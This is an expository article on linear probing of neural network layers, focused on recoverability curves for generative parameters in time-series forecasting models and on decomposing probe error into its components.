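# Linear-probe error across network depth as a measure of whether a parameter is encoded

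## What a recoverability curve measures

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network contains. A researcher runs inputs through the network, records the intermediate values it computes, and fits a linear model that predicts some property of the input from those values. Sometimes the property is a generative parameter, which is a number the researcher set when producing the input, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. The researcher can fit one such model at every layer and plot the error against depth to get a recoverability curve. Researchers commonly take a drop in this curve as a sign that the network encodes the parameter.

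Much recent work of this kind studies time-series foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many time series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. They suit the method well because researchers can generate a series from an equation and therefore know the true parameter values exactly.

### Layers, probes and error

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. A transformer, the architecture of most language models and many forecasting models, first splits its input into a sequence of pieces. These are word fragments for text, and single values or short stretches of values for a time series. The network holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each piece, and every layer updates all of these vectors. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position in the sequence for one input.

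Training adjusts the network's weights, and each layer's computation depends on them. Probing starts after training and leaves the network unchanged, because the researcher works on copies of the hidden states.

A linear probe for a numerical target is ordinary linear regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own coefficient, sums the products and adds a constant (which strictly makes the map affine, but papers use "linear" and "affine" interchangeably). It cannot square an entry or multiply two entries together. If the parameter depends nonlinearly on the input, the probe can succeed only if earlier layers have already computed the nonlinear part, which is the main reason to use such a limited probe.

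A regression with hundreds of coefficients can match its training examples partly by chance, so the researcher scores the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit it. The usual score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the true parameter and the probe's prediction. If the true slope is 0.30 and the probe outputs 0.25, the squared error for that example is 0.0025. Squaring means that one miss of 0.2 adds as much to the total as four misses of 0.1. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always output the average slope would have an error equal to the variance of the slopes, so that variance is a natural baseline for judging whether an error is low.

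### From class labels to generative parameters

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the layer-by-layer version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of several image-recognition networks, which let them measure every layer without affecting the network. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so a poor result cannot come from getting stuck in a bad local minimum.

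Alain and Bengio's best-known curve comes from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last, and it rose only once in between, by one percentage point. Part of that fall may be due to the set-up, because they averaged each channel over the whole image before fitting the probes. As a result, the probe on the input had three numbers to work from, while the probe on the last block had 2,048.

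The fall also looks paradoxical, as Alain and Bengio pointed out. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input. Write $\theta$ for the quantity of interest and $H^{(l)}$ for everything the network holds at layer $l$. Then

$$I(\theta; H^{(l+1)}) \le I(\theta; H^{(l)}),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The probes improved anyway because the deeper layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could pick up. To illustrate, they printed a picture of a lion next to a hex dump, a listing of raw bytes. The hex dump holds more information, but only the picture is any use to a person who needs to run.

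In a transformer, the inequality applies to all the hidden states of a layer together, but not to a single position or an average over positions, because the model moves information between positions. The hidden state at the last position can therefore gain information with depth.

Later work probed for numbers instead of class labels. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on small regression problems. Each input was a series of example pairs that followed a linear rule, and the network had to predict the next output without being given the rule's coefficients. They then froze the network and trained probes to recover the least-squares estimate of those coefficients, measuring squared error on held-out hidden states. The estimate became predictable only around layer 12, while a simpler quantity used to calculate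 it became predictable around layer 7. This result is not strictly a recoverability curve, because the probes also learned which positions to read from and a small nonlinear probe did better than the linear one.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, reduced the problem to one coefficient, $y = wx$. They generated 5,000 series with $w$ between −0.75 and 0.75, trained 25 transformers of different sizes, and probed for $w$ at each depth. The probes often found $w$ encoded linearly in the larger networks, but often found no encoding of any form in the smaller ones. They then studied simulated mass-on-a-spring oscillators. The basic tool has changed little since. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports affine probes at every point of an eight-block transformer, fitted by least squares to about 1.2 million pairs of hidden state and simulator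 state.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, trained linear classifiers at each layer to distinguish straight-line series from sinusoidal ones. Identifying the type of series is easier than recovering its parameter values, which is what a recoverability curve measures. Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026), in *Aionoscope*, found that a probe can detect a periodic component from a hidden state without being able to recover the component's timing, phase, amplitude or frequency. They tested one synthetic generator and one style of probe, but the distinction between detecting a component and recovering its parameters holds in general.

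### The definition of the curve

The clearest statement of the procedure comes from Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. A researcher generates $N$ series, each with known parameters, and runs them through a frozen network. At layer $l$ the network produces one hidden state per position. The researcher pools these into a single vector $z_i^{(l)}$ for series $i$ and fits an affine probe:

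$$\hat\theta_i^{(l)} = W^{(l)} z_i^{(l)} + b^{(l)}.$$

The height of the curve at layer $l$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \theta_i - \hat\theta_i^{(l)} \right\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true parameter of series $i$, and the hat marks the probe's prediction. $W^{(l)}$ holds the probe's coefficients, one for each entry of the pooled vector, and $b^{(l)}$ is the constant term. For a held-out error, the sum in the second formula runs over the $N$ series not used to fit the probe. Pandey and colleagues describe $\mathcal{L}^{(l)}$ as "quantifying parameter recoverability across depth".

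The double bars denote the length of a vector, which for a single parameter is just the absolute difference. If $\theta_i$ contains several parameters, the formula adds up their squared errors, and the parameter with the widest numerical range can dominate the sum. A curve meant to describe one parameter should therefore use only that parameter's error.

The definition uses "Pool" without specifying the pooling method. Two common choices, averaging over positions and keeping only the last position, can give different curves for the same network.

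Each layer $l$ has its own probe, with separately fitted $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$. The curve therefore shows how well the best linear readout does at each depth, and does not follow one signal through the network. Two neighbouring layers can have the same error even though their probes rely on quite different combinations of entries. The error at each depth is also a sum of several components, not all of which can fall.

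### Two studies of forecasting models

Pandey and colleagues applied this procedure to seven synthetic "concepts", each defined by its own equation. Three are a straight-line trend with slope $\beta$, a random walk with drift $\mu$, and a first-order autoregression, in which each value equals a fraction $\phi$ of the previous value plus noise. Two more have a sudden change at time $\tau$, in either the level or the variance of the series. The last two are a sum of sinusoids and a sinusoid with an irregularly stretched time axis, and the parameter of interest for both is frequency. The researchers probed the public versions of Chronos, which turns each value into a discrete token, and MOMENT, which reads the series in short patches. For each concept, they trained the probes on 80% of the series, used the other 20% for validation, and reported mean squared error by layer. They also tested the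 same probes on composite series built from pairs of concepts.

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of nine frozen forecasting models with three to twenty layers and roughly 0.8 million to 453 million weights. Their series follow thirteen "laws", ten with one parameter of interest and three with two or three that vary together. For each parameter, they generated 131,070 sequences for training, 16,380 for validation and 32,770 for testing. At each layer they fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They chose the layer and the penalty using the validation data, then ran the test once. They scored probes by correlation rather than squared error, dividing the correlation between the probe's output and the true parameter by the correlation that the posterior mean achieves. The posterior mean is the average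 value of the parameter given the observed series, and they calculated it using information the forecasting model did not have, such as the law and the noise level. Separately, they measured how the forecast changed when they changed one parameter of a series and held everything else fixed.

### Four claims behind the word "encoded"

Belinkov observed that researchers describe good probe performance with words such as quality, readability and usability, often without defining them. "Encoded" has the same problem. It can mean that the hidden state contains information about the parameter, that a linear probe can read it, that training made it readable, or that the network uses it to produce its output. A parameter that a linear probe can read must be present in the hidden state, and one that the network uses must be present somewhere in the network. Otherwise, these claims imply little about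 each other, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A parameter is present in a layer if the layer contains any information about it, in any form. A held-out error well below the parameter's variance is enough to show presence, but a high error does not show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from work by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while those trained to classify pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other, so the colours must also have been recoverable, though not by a linear probe.

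The curve directly measures linear accessibility. Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a network linearly represents a feature at a given layer if some $W$ and $b$ give a probe whose expected loss, over a stated distribution of inputs, is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The distribution matters because the slope of a steep trend in light noise may be accessible at a layer where the slope of a shallow trend in heavy noise is not. Whether a parameter is encoded also has no yes-or-no answer until someone chooses $\varepsilon$.

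Whether training deserves the credit is a further matter. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random weights were already enough to bring the probes' test error down from 8% to 2% over the course of the layers. Some parameters do not even need a network. The standard least-squares estimate of a trend's slope is

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_t (t-c)\,x_t}{\sum_t (t-c)^2},$$

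where $x_t$ is the value at time $t$ and $c$ is the midpoint of the series. This is a weighted sum of the raw values, exactly the kind of calculation a linear probe can do. A layer that passed the series through untouched would look excellent on a curve for slope.

The claim most readers care about is that the network uses the parameter, but this claim is the furthest from what a probe tests. Lee and colleagues call forming a representation and using it logically distinct. In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a network is given $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$ and must predict $y_2 = wx_2$. It can compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and multiply by $x_2$, or it can compute $x_2/x_1$ and multiply by $y_1$, which gives the right answer without forming $w$. The hidden state may also contain $w$ as a by-product that no later step uses. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore set different criteria for encoding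 and for use, and Yang and colleagues measure the recovery of a parameter separately from the forecast's response to it. A recoverability curve cannot replace the second measurement because it is calculated without the network's output. Deleting every layer above the one being probed would not change the probe's error there.

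## Four components of the error, and which of them can fall

A linear probe makes errors for four reasons. The input leaves some uncertainty about the parameter, the network may discard information before the layer, the layer may hold information in a form that a linear probe cannot use, and the probe's coefficients are estimated from a limited number of examples. Under squared error, these contributions add up exactly to the expected held-out error. They change differently with depth, so the meaning of a falling error curve depends on which of them fell.

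### Deriving the split

Write $\theta$ for the parameter, $X$ for everything the network receives as input, and $H$ for the vector that the probe reads at some layer. Four predictions of $\theta$ matter here, each more restricted than the one before it:

- $m_X = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid X]$, the posterior mean, which is the best possible estimate from the input;
- $m_H = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid H]$, the best estimate from the hidden state, using any function at all;
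- $a_H$, the best affine function of the hidden state, which is the probe that unlimited training data would produce;
- $\hat a_H$, the probe that the researcher actually fits on a finite training set.

The probe's error on one example is the sum of the steps between these predictions:

$$\theta - \hat a_H = (\theta - m_X) + (m_X - m_H) + (m_H - a_H) + (a_H - \hat a_H).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging, over new examples and over possible training sets, gives

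$$\mathbb{E}(\theta - \hat a_H)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\theta - m_X)^2}_{\text{(a) error floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(m_X - m_H)^2}_{\text{(b) information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(m_H - a_H)^2}_{\text{(c) linearity gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(a_H - \hat a_H)^2}_{\text{(d) fitting error}}.$$

The error floor is the variance of the parameter given the input, averaged over inputs. For example, a short, noisy series does not contain enough information to determine its underlying slope exactly, so no network can recover it exactly. The floor does not depend on the hidden state, so it adds the same amount to the error at every depth. Researchers can often compute it for synthetic data.

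Information loss measures how much worse the best estimate is when it is computed from the hidden state instead of the input. It is zero whenever the hidden state determines the posterior mean, even if the hidden state retains nothing else about the series.

The linearity gap is the error added by restricting the readout to affine functions. Fitting error is the further error from estimating that readout with limited data. Error caused by a ridge penalty also counts as fitting error, because a penalised probe is still affine but its coefficients differ from those of the best affine readout.

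### Why the cross terms vanish

Squaring a sum of four terms also produces six products of different terms, and the formula is exact only if each product averages to zero.

Three of the products contain $\theta - m_X$. This difference averages to zero for any fixed input, because $m_X$ is defined as the average of $\theta$ for that input. The other factor in each product is constant once the input and the training set are fixed, so each product also averages to zero.

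Two more products contain $m_X - m_H$. Many inputs can lead to the same hidden state, and $m_H$ is the average of $m_X$ over those inputs, so the difference averages to zero for any fixed hidden state. The other factor in each product depends only on the hidden state and the training set.

The last product is $(m_H - a_H)(a_H - \hat a_H)$. The residual of the best affine probe, $\theta - a_H$, has mean zero and zero covariance with every entry of $H$, because otherwise adjusting the constant or one of the coefficients would lower the error. The residual $\theta - m_H$ has the same property, and so does the difference between the two residuals, $m_H - a_H$. For any given training set, $a_H - \hat a_H$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $H$ plus a constant, so this product also averages to zero.

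These arguments require squared error, an affine probe, and test examples independent of everything used to fit the probe. Choosing the ridge penalty using the test set breaks the last condition. The best affine probe $a_H$ is defined for the distribution of the test data, so if the training series come from a different distribution, adding more of them will not bring the fitting error to zero.

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, derived a related four-part split for image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into vectors. They ordered settings by increasing expected error, from the best encoder and probe that the architecture allows to the pair as actually trained, and defined the components as the differences between consecutive settings. Their method works for any loss. It also separates the error from pretraining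 the encoder on limited data, which matters for building a better encoder but not for examining a frozen one. Their version of fitting error was the largest component in recent encoders, so it is unsafe to assume that this term is negligible.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose that each layer computes its full state from the full state of the layer before, with no other source of information. Any estimate that someone can calculate from layer $l+1$ is then also available at layer $l$, by applying the network's own computation first. The best estimate at layer $l$ must be at least as good as this one, so

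$$\mathbb{E}\big(\theta - m_{H^{(l+1)}}\big)^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big(\theta - m_{H^{(l)}}\big)^2.$$

This is the squared-error version of the mutual-information inequality in the previous section, and both are forms of the data processing inequality. Each side of the squared-error version equals the error floor plus the information loss at that layer. Since the floor is the same on both sides, information loss can only stay constant or grow with depth. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the equivalent result for two-class problems, that the best possible classifier makes at least as many mistakes on processed data as on the original data.

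A fall in the curve must then come from the linearity gap or from fitting error.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as how much access to the data reduces the best loss achievable by a fixed family of predictors. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which processing the data cannot increase. If it contains only linear regressions with squared error, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target, and processing can increase it. In their example, anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information about any topic. A language model limited to reading text would still learn almost nothing from the encrypted version.

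### A three-layer example

Let the input $x$ be a standard normal number and let the target be $x^2$ plus independent noise with variance 0.5. The first layer holds $x$, the second holds both $x$ and $x^2$, and the third holds only a yes-or-no value for whether $|x|$ exceeds 1. With unlimited training data there is no fitting error, which leaves the other three components:

| Layer | What it holds | Error floor | Information loss | Linearity gap | Total error |
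|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | $x$ and $x^2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | whether $x$ lies outside −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.42 |

The variance of $x^2$ is 2, so the target's total variance is 2.5. A linear probe at layer 1 explains none of it. The covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[x^3]$, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel, so the best affine probe outputs the target's mean, 1, for every input. Layer 1 still contains all the available information about the target, because $x^2$ can be computed from $x$. The whole reducible error of 2 is therefore linearity gap.

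Layer 2 does the squaring, and the error drops to the floor. The drop makes it look as if information about the target first appears at layer 2, although that layer only changes the information's format.

Layer 3 preserves only whether the input $x$ lies outside the range −1 to 1, as about 32% of inputs do. The average of $x^2$ is 2.53 for those inputs and 0.29 for the others, and the best estimate of $x^2$ from layer 3 is the average for the input's group. The variance of $x^2$ within the two groups, 0.92 on average, cannot be recovered. There is no linearity gap, because an affine function of a yes-or-no value can produce any pair of outputs.

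Layer 3 has a lower probe error than layer 1 but holds far less information, so probe error does not rank layers by how much information they contain. A probe that could square its inputs would have errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.42 at layers 1, 2 and 3. These errors never fall with depth, as the data processing inequality requires.

### The linearity gap in trained networks

Real networks can have gaps as large as the one at layer 1. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. That output network solved about 95% of held-out problems, while a linear probe trained on the same hidden states solved about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs where the transformer happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, but the network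 could do the task without that arrangement.

This matters for generative parameters because models are rarely trained to output them. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the same labels the networks were trained to predict. Those networks ended in a linear classifier, so training directly favored making the labels linearly separable at the last layer. They describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. A forecasting model outputs future values, not the slope or frequency behind them, so training doesn't directly favor a linear encoding of the parameter even at the last layer.

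The linearity gap can also widen with depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of 25 language models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear classifiers had accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, and then declined. Among the English models, accuracy fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 0.9 to 0.3. Small nonlinear classifiers declined less, which suggests that part of the drop came from a growing linearity gap. The rest may be information loss at the word's own position, or a limitation of the nonlinear classifiers. Grammatical form, such as tense or number, stayed linearly readable throughout the same models.

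*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how to separate the two explanations. It studies MDM, a network that turns a sentence into a human movement by removing noise in steps. At every step, MDM also outputs an estimate of the finished movement, computed from its last layer and the noisy input. A fifth of the way through the steps, a linear probe on the last layer, which was the best one, predicted the balance of the finished movement with an R² of 0.84, while a linear probe on the network's own estimate reached only 0.72. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the network had lost information between its last layer and its output.

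Ghorbani then allowed nonlinear readouts and tuned them all in the same way. For balance, the estimate alone reached 0.889, and adding the layer did not improve the score, so the difference between the linear probes came from the format. For the rate at which a jumping body falls, however, adding a layer raised R² by about 0.08, which is consistent with real information loss.

In forecasting models, Yang and colleagues compared their ridge probes with small nonlinear probes at the same layers. For the frequency of an oscillation, they divided each probe's correlation by the posterior mean's. This ratio was higher for the nonlinear probe by a median of 0.046 across nine models, so some linearity gap remained even at the layers where the linear probe did best. Such a comparison tends to understate the gap, because a small nonlinear probe can also fall short of the best estimate and has its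 own fitting error.

### Falls that come from fitting error

Fitting error can fall with depth even if the first three components do not change. Turgeman and Tirer study an example with two classes of data, each forming a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. A classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from examples and assigns new points to the nearer centre. This classifier is optimal with unlimited examples. Turgeman and Tirer show that, for any finite number of examples split equally between the classes, projecting the data onto fewer dimensions lowers the error, provided the distance between the centres stays the same. The projection adds no information, but it removes directions that contain only noise, so noise affects the classifier less. A layer that removes noise in this way would lower a probe's error too.

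Fitting error also tends to rise and fall with the other three components. For ordinary least squares with $p$ entries in the hidden state and $n$ training examples, it is roughly $p/n$ times their sum when $n$ is much larger than $p$. When the linearity gap closes, fitting error shrinks too, so the measured error falls slightly more than it would from the change in format alone.

With unlimited data, giving a readout more inputs can never lower its score, because the readout could ignore them. But in a second version of the motion model, Ghorbani found that adding the layer to the network's estimate lowered the R² for balance by 0.002. Such a drop can only come from the difficulty of fitting a larger readout on finite data.

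### When information can arrive from elsewhere

The argument that information loss cannot shrink assumes that the probe reads the whole state of a layer. In Time-MoE, a transformer forecasting model that assigns a position to each value of the series, a single layer holds 256 vectors of 768 entries, or 196,608 numbers per series. A probe that read all of them would have more coefficients than Yang and colleagues had series to fit. Researchers therefore read one position, a few positions, or an average across positions.

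A single position can gain information from the others through attention. Suppose a sequence consists of two independent standard normal numbers, the target is the first number plus noise of variance 0.5, and the probe reads only the second position. Before any attention, the second position contains no information about the first number, so the error is 1.5, of which 0.5 is the floor and 1 is information loss. If the next layer copies the first number into the second position, the error falls to 0.5. This time the fall is entirely in information loss, although the two positions together have gained no information.

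Averaging over positions has the same effect for a different reason. Suppose each position initially holds one value of an autoregressive series. The average over positions is then the mean of the series, which carries little information about the coefficient (how strongly each value depends on the one before), even though the positions together hold the values needed to estimate it. If a later layer computes the product of neighbouring values at each position, the average becomes an estimate of how neighbouring values vary together, which is very informative about the coefficient. Alain and Bengio's shortcut for very large layers, probing a fixed random subset of the entries, also breaks the chain between layers.

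This may help to explain one of the clearest falls in error that Yang and colleagues report. Their probes read the last position and up to five earlier ones, at most 16 steps back. In Time-MoE these are six individual time steps out of 256, whereas the other models group many values into each position. Time-MoE's first-layer scores for oscillation frequency and seasonal dependence were 0.04 and 0.03, close to chance, and both rose strongly in later layers. Its first-layer score averaged 0.53 over eight parameters, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the other models. Either information arriving at the six positions or a closing linearity gap would produce this pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

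The inequality also need not hold from one layer to the next when later layers receive separate inputs. MotionDiffuse, the other motion model in Ghorbani's study, receives the text prompt again at every layer, so a later layer may contain information about the prompt that an earlier layer had lost. Ghorbani therefore counts the text as part of the state when applying the inequality to that model. The decoder of an encoder-decoder forecasting model needs similar treatment because each of its layers can use the encoder's output.

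### Why some parameters start at zero linear access

The first layer of the three-layer example may look contrived, but common time-series parameters behave in the same way. One of them is the coefficient $\phi$ of a first-order autoregression:

$$x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose the noise $\varepsilon_t$ and the starting value are symmetric around zero. Reversing all their signs reverses the sign of the whole series, so $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely for every value of $\phi$.

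An affine probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ outputs $b + w \cdot x$ for the series and $b - w \cdot x$ for the mirror image. Both have the same $\phi$, and the average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi - b - w \cdot x\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi - b + w \cdot x\big)^2 = (\phi - b)^2 + (w \cdot x)^2.$$

The second term on the right can only add to the error, so the best linear probe sets all its weights to zero and always outputs the mean of $\phi$. Its error then equals the variance of $\phi$. The series still contains information about $\phi$. The usual estimate divides $\sum_t x_t x_{t-1}$ by $\sum_t x_{t-1}^2$, and both sums stay the same when every $x_t$ changes sign. At the input, the linearity gap accounts for all of the probe's error above the error floor.

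A linear embedding cannot reduce this error, because an affine probe on its output is also an affine probe on its input. Many forecasting models first subtract the mean of a series and divide by its standard deviation. This still turns the mirror image of a series into the mirror image of the normalised series, so the same argument applies. The error can start to fall only once the network computes something that does not simply change sign with the input, such as a product of two values.

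The same symmetry applies to the frequency of an oscillation with a random phase, because shifting a sine wave by half a cycle turns it upside down. Yang and colleagues' linear controls on the raw input scored about zero for both frequency and the autoregressive coefficient, and 1.00 for trend slope.

The symmetry comes from how the researcher generates the data, and a small change can remove it. If every autoregressive series started at 5, the next value would average $5\phi$, and a linear probe could partly recover the coefficient from the raw series.

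### The general condition

Symmetry is sufficient for zero linear access but not necessary. What matters is the covariance between the parameter and each entry of the vector that the probe reads. With unlimited data, the best affine probe lowers the error below the parameter's variance by

$$\Sigma_{\theta H}\, \Sigma_{HH}^{+}\, \Sigma_{H\theta},$$

where $\Sigma_{H\theta}$ lists the covariances of the entries with the parameter, $\Sigma_{\theta H}$ is the same list written as a row, and $\Sigma_{HH}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the entries' own covariance matrix. This quantity is zero exactly when every covariance in the list is zero.

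In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) base a method for deleting a concept from a network's hidden states on this condition. For class labels, they prove the stronger result that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every entry of the hidden state has zero covariance with every label. This is equivalent to all classes having the same average hidden state. They note that the covariance condition also applies to continuous targets as long as the loss is squared error.

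A regression probe on a continuous parameter can show no linear access even when a classification probe on the same hidden states would show some. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ is symmetric around zero and a layer holds $\theta^2$. Their covariance is zero, so a linear regression does no better than always predicting the mean. If the researcher instead sorted $\theta$ into several bins and trained a linear classifier, the average hidden state would differ between bins and the classifier would beat a constant guess.

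Zero covariance is also much weaker than independence. Nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept that every linear predictor misses, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erasure methods with them. Ghorbani found a case where very little nonlinearity was enough. Earlier work on the video model Wan 2.1 had reported that a linear probe on its compressed video input performed at chance when judging whether a scene was physically plausible. Ghorbani used a fixed operation to compute the size of the local changes from frame to frame, and a linear readout of those sizes picked the plausible video in 78% of pairs.

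A trend's slope is the opposite case. Its least-squares estimate is a weighted sum of the raw values, so the slope's covariance with the input is far from zero. If the slope, the baseline and the noise all follow normal distributions, as in the data for Yang and colleagues' raw-input controls, the posterior mean is an affine function of the series and the linearity gap at the input is exactly zero. With a uniform distribution of slopes, as in their main comparison, the posterior mean also pulls estimates near the ends of the range inwards, which leaves a small gap. With normal distributions, a probe with unlimited data and access to the whole input already reaches the error floor, so no layer can improve on it. If the measured error for slope still falls with depth, either information has moved into the positions that the probe reads or the probe has become easier to fit.

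## Choosing the parameter and generating the data

Every component of the error depends on the data as well as on the network. Widening the range of slopes or reducing the noise will change the curve even if the network stays the same. To judge a curve, readers therefore need to know the parameter, its units, its range and how everything else in the series behaves.

### Parameters that the series determines

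A parameter is a sensible target only if changing it changes the series. Some numbers in a generator fail this test. In a linear state-space model, for example, a matrix $A$ moves an unobserved vector forward one step at a time, and the observed series is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. Rewriting the vector in other coordinates changes the entries of $A$ but not the observations, so the observations do not determine those entries. Yang and colleagues instead probe for the magnitude and angle of the eigenvalues of $A$, which are the same in all coordinates and set how fast the oscillations fade and cycle.

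Other parameters are recoverable only over part of their range. When a quantity relaxes exponentially towards a resting level, a very slow decay looks like a straight line and a very fast one ends almost immediately. At either extreme, quite different rates produce nearly the same series, and Yang and colleagues restrict the decay rate to avoid both. They also leave the drift of a random walk out of their parameter scores, because they could not get a stable estimate of how recoverable it is from a finite series.

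### Coordinates

Probing for a frequency and probing for its logarithm are different tests, because neither quantity is an affine function of the other. One can be linearly accessible at a layer when the other is not. Squared error also weights the series differently for the two targets.

Yang and colleagues generate oscillations with periods between 2.5 and 4,096 steps, drawn uniformly on a log scale, and probe for the angular frequency $\omega = 2\pi/\text{period}$. Half of the periods are longer than about 101 steps, so half of the frequencies lie below 0.062, in a range that extends to 2.51. A probe that predicted zero for this entire slower half would add less than 0.1% of the parameter's variance to its error. If the target were log frequency, the slower half would cover half of the range, and mistaking a period of 200 for 400 would produce the same error as mistaking 5 for 10. Log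 frequency is the better choice when ratios matter, as they usually do over a range this wide. Yang and colleagues do use logarithms for the width of a pulse and the amplitude ratio of two tones.

A phase needs more care because it is an angle. Phases of 0.01 and 6.27 radians describe almost the same wave, but as plain numbers they are nearly as far apart as two phases can be. Suppose a hidden state contains the sine and cosine of a uniformly distributed phase $\varphi$, with no error at all. The best linear probe for the raw angle then has

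$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\varphi, \sin\varphi)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\sin\varphi)\,\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)} = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{\pi^2}{3}} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

The cosine drops out because its covariance with the angle is zero. The remaining 39% of the variance is error due solely to the choice of coordinate. Two probes, one for $\sin\varphi$ and one for $\cos\varphi$, would each explain all of the variance in their target.

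*Aionoscope* uses the raw angle, from 0 to $2\pi$. On its hardest mixtures, the best R² across 37 systems was 0.29 for the phase of a sine wave, compared with 0.97 for the frequency. Since 0.29 is well below 0.61, the choice of coordinate cannot fully explain the low phase score. Averaging over positions may also blur the phase, and each series contained two other components. The gap between phase and frequency is therefore weaker evidence about the networks than it seems.

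Phase also needs a reference time. If the frequency varies between series, the phase at the first step and the phase at the last step are different parameters, and converting one into the other requires the frequency and a nonlinear calculation.

When networks take inputs of different lengths, the choice of units also matters. Yang and colleagues express many of their parameters relative to the input, such as the number of cycles it contains, so that a value means much the same thing at 256 steps as at 512. In *Aionoscope*, the frequency range depends on each model's input length, so the tasks are related but differ between models.

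### The error floor for a trend

For a straight-line trend, the error floor takes a few lines of arithmetic. In one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the slope $S$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and each series has 256 steps. The least-squares estimate of the slope then has a standard error of

$$\sigma_{\hat S} = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-c)^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{1{,}398{,}080}} \approx 0.0085,$$

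where $c$ is the midpoint of the series. This is large next to slopes that are typically around 0.02, so the best estimate also uses the distribution of slopes and shrinks the least-squares value towards zero. With normal distributions, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and the variance that remains is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.02^2} + \frac{1}{0.0085^2}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.00006.$$

The slope's variance is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, and the error floor is 15% of that, so no probe on any layer of any network can have an expected R² above 0.85 on these data. If a curve levels off at 0.85, the limit comes from the data, and the network has not lost any information about the slope.

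The floor also fixes the best possible correlation. The covariance of a posterior mean with the parameter equals the posterior mean's own variance, so if $r^\star$ is the correlation between them,

$$\text{error floor} = \left(1 - r^{\star 2}\right)\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

For a floor of 15%, the calculation above gives $r^\star \approx 0.921$, and Yang and colleagues report 0.922. The difference comes from the average level of the series. This average provides weak extra evidence about the slope, because a rising line has a higher average than a falling one with the same starting point.

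The same formula gives a floor for each of their other correlations. Their autoregressive coefficient is uniform between 0.02 and 0.98 and has $r^\star = 0.976$, so its floor is about 0.0036, or 5% of its variance.

The floor has to be recomputed whenever the data change. For a model with 512-step inputs, Yang and colleagues double the noise to 20, but the longer series still determines the slope better, and the floor falls to 8% of the variance. The floor also depends on the coordinate, because the posterior mean of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the posterior mean.

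### The posterior-mean reference for harder parameters

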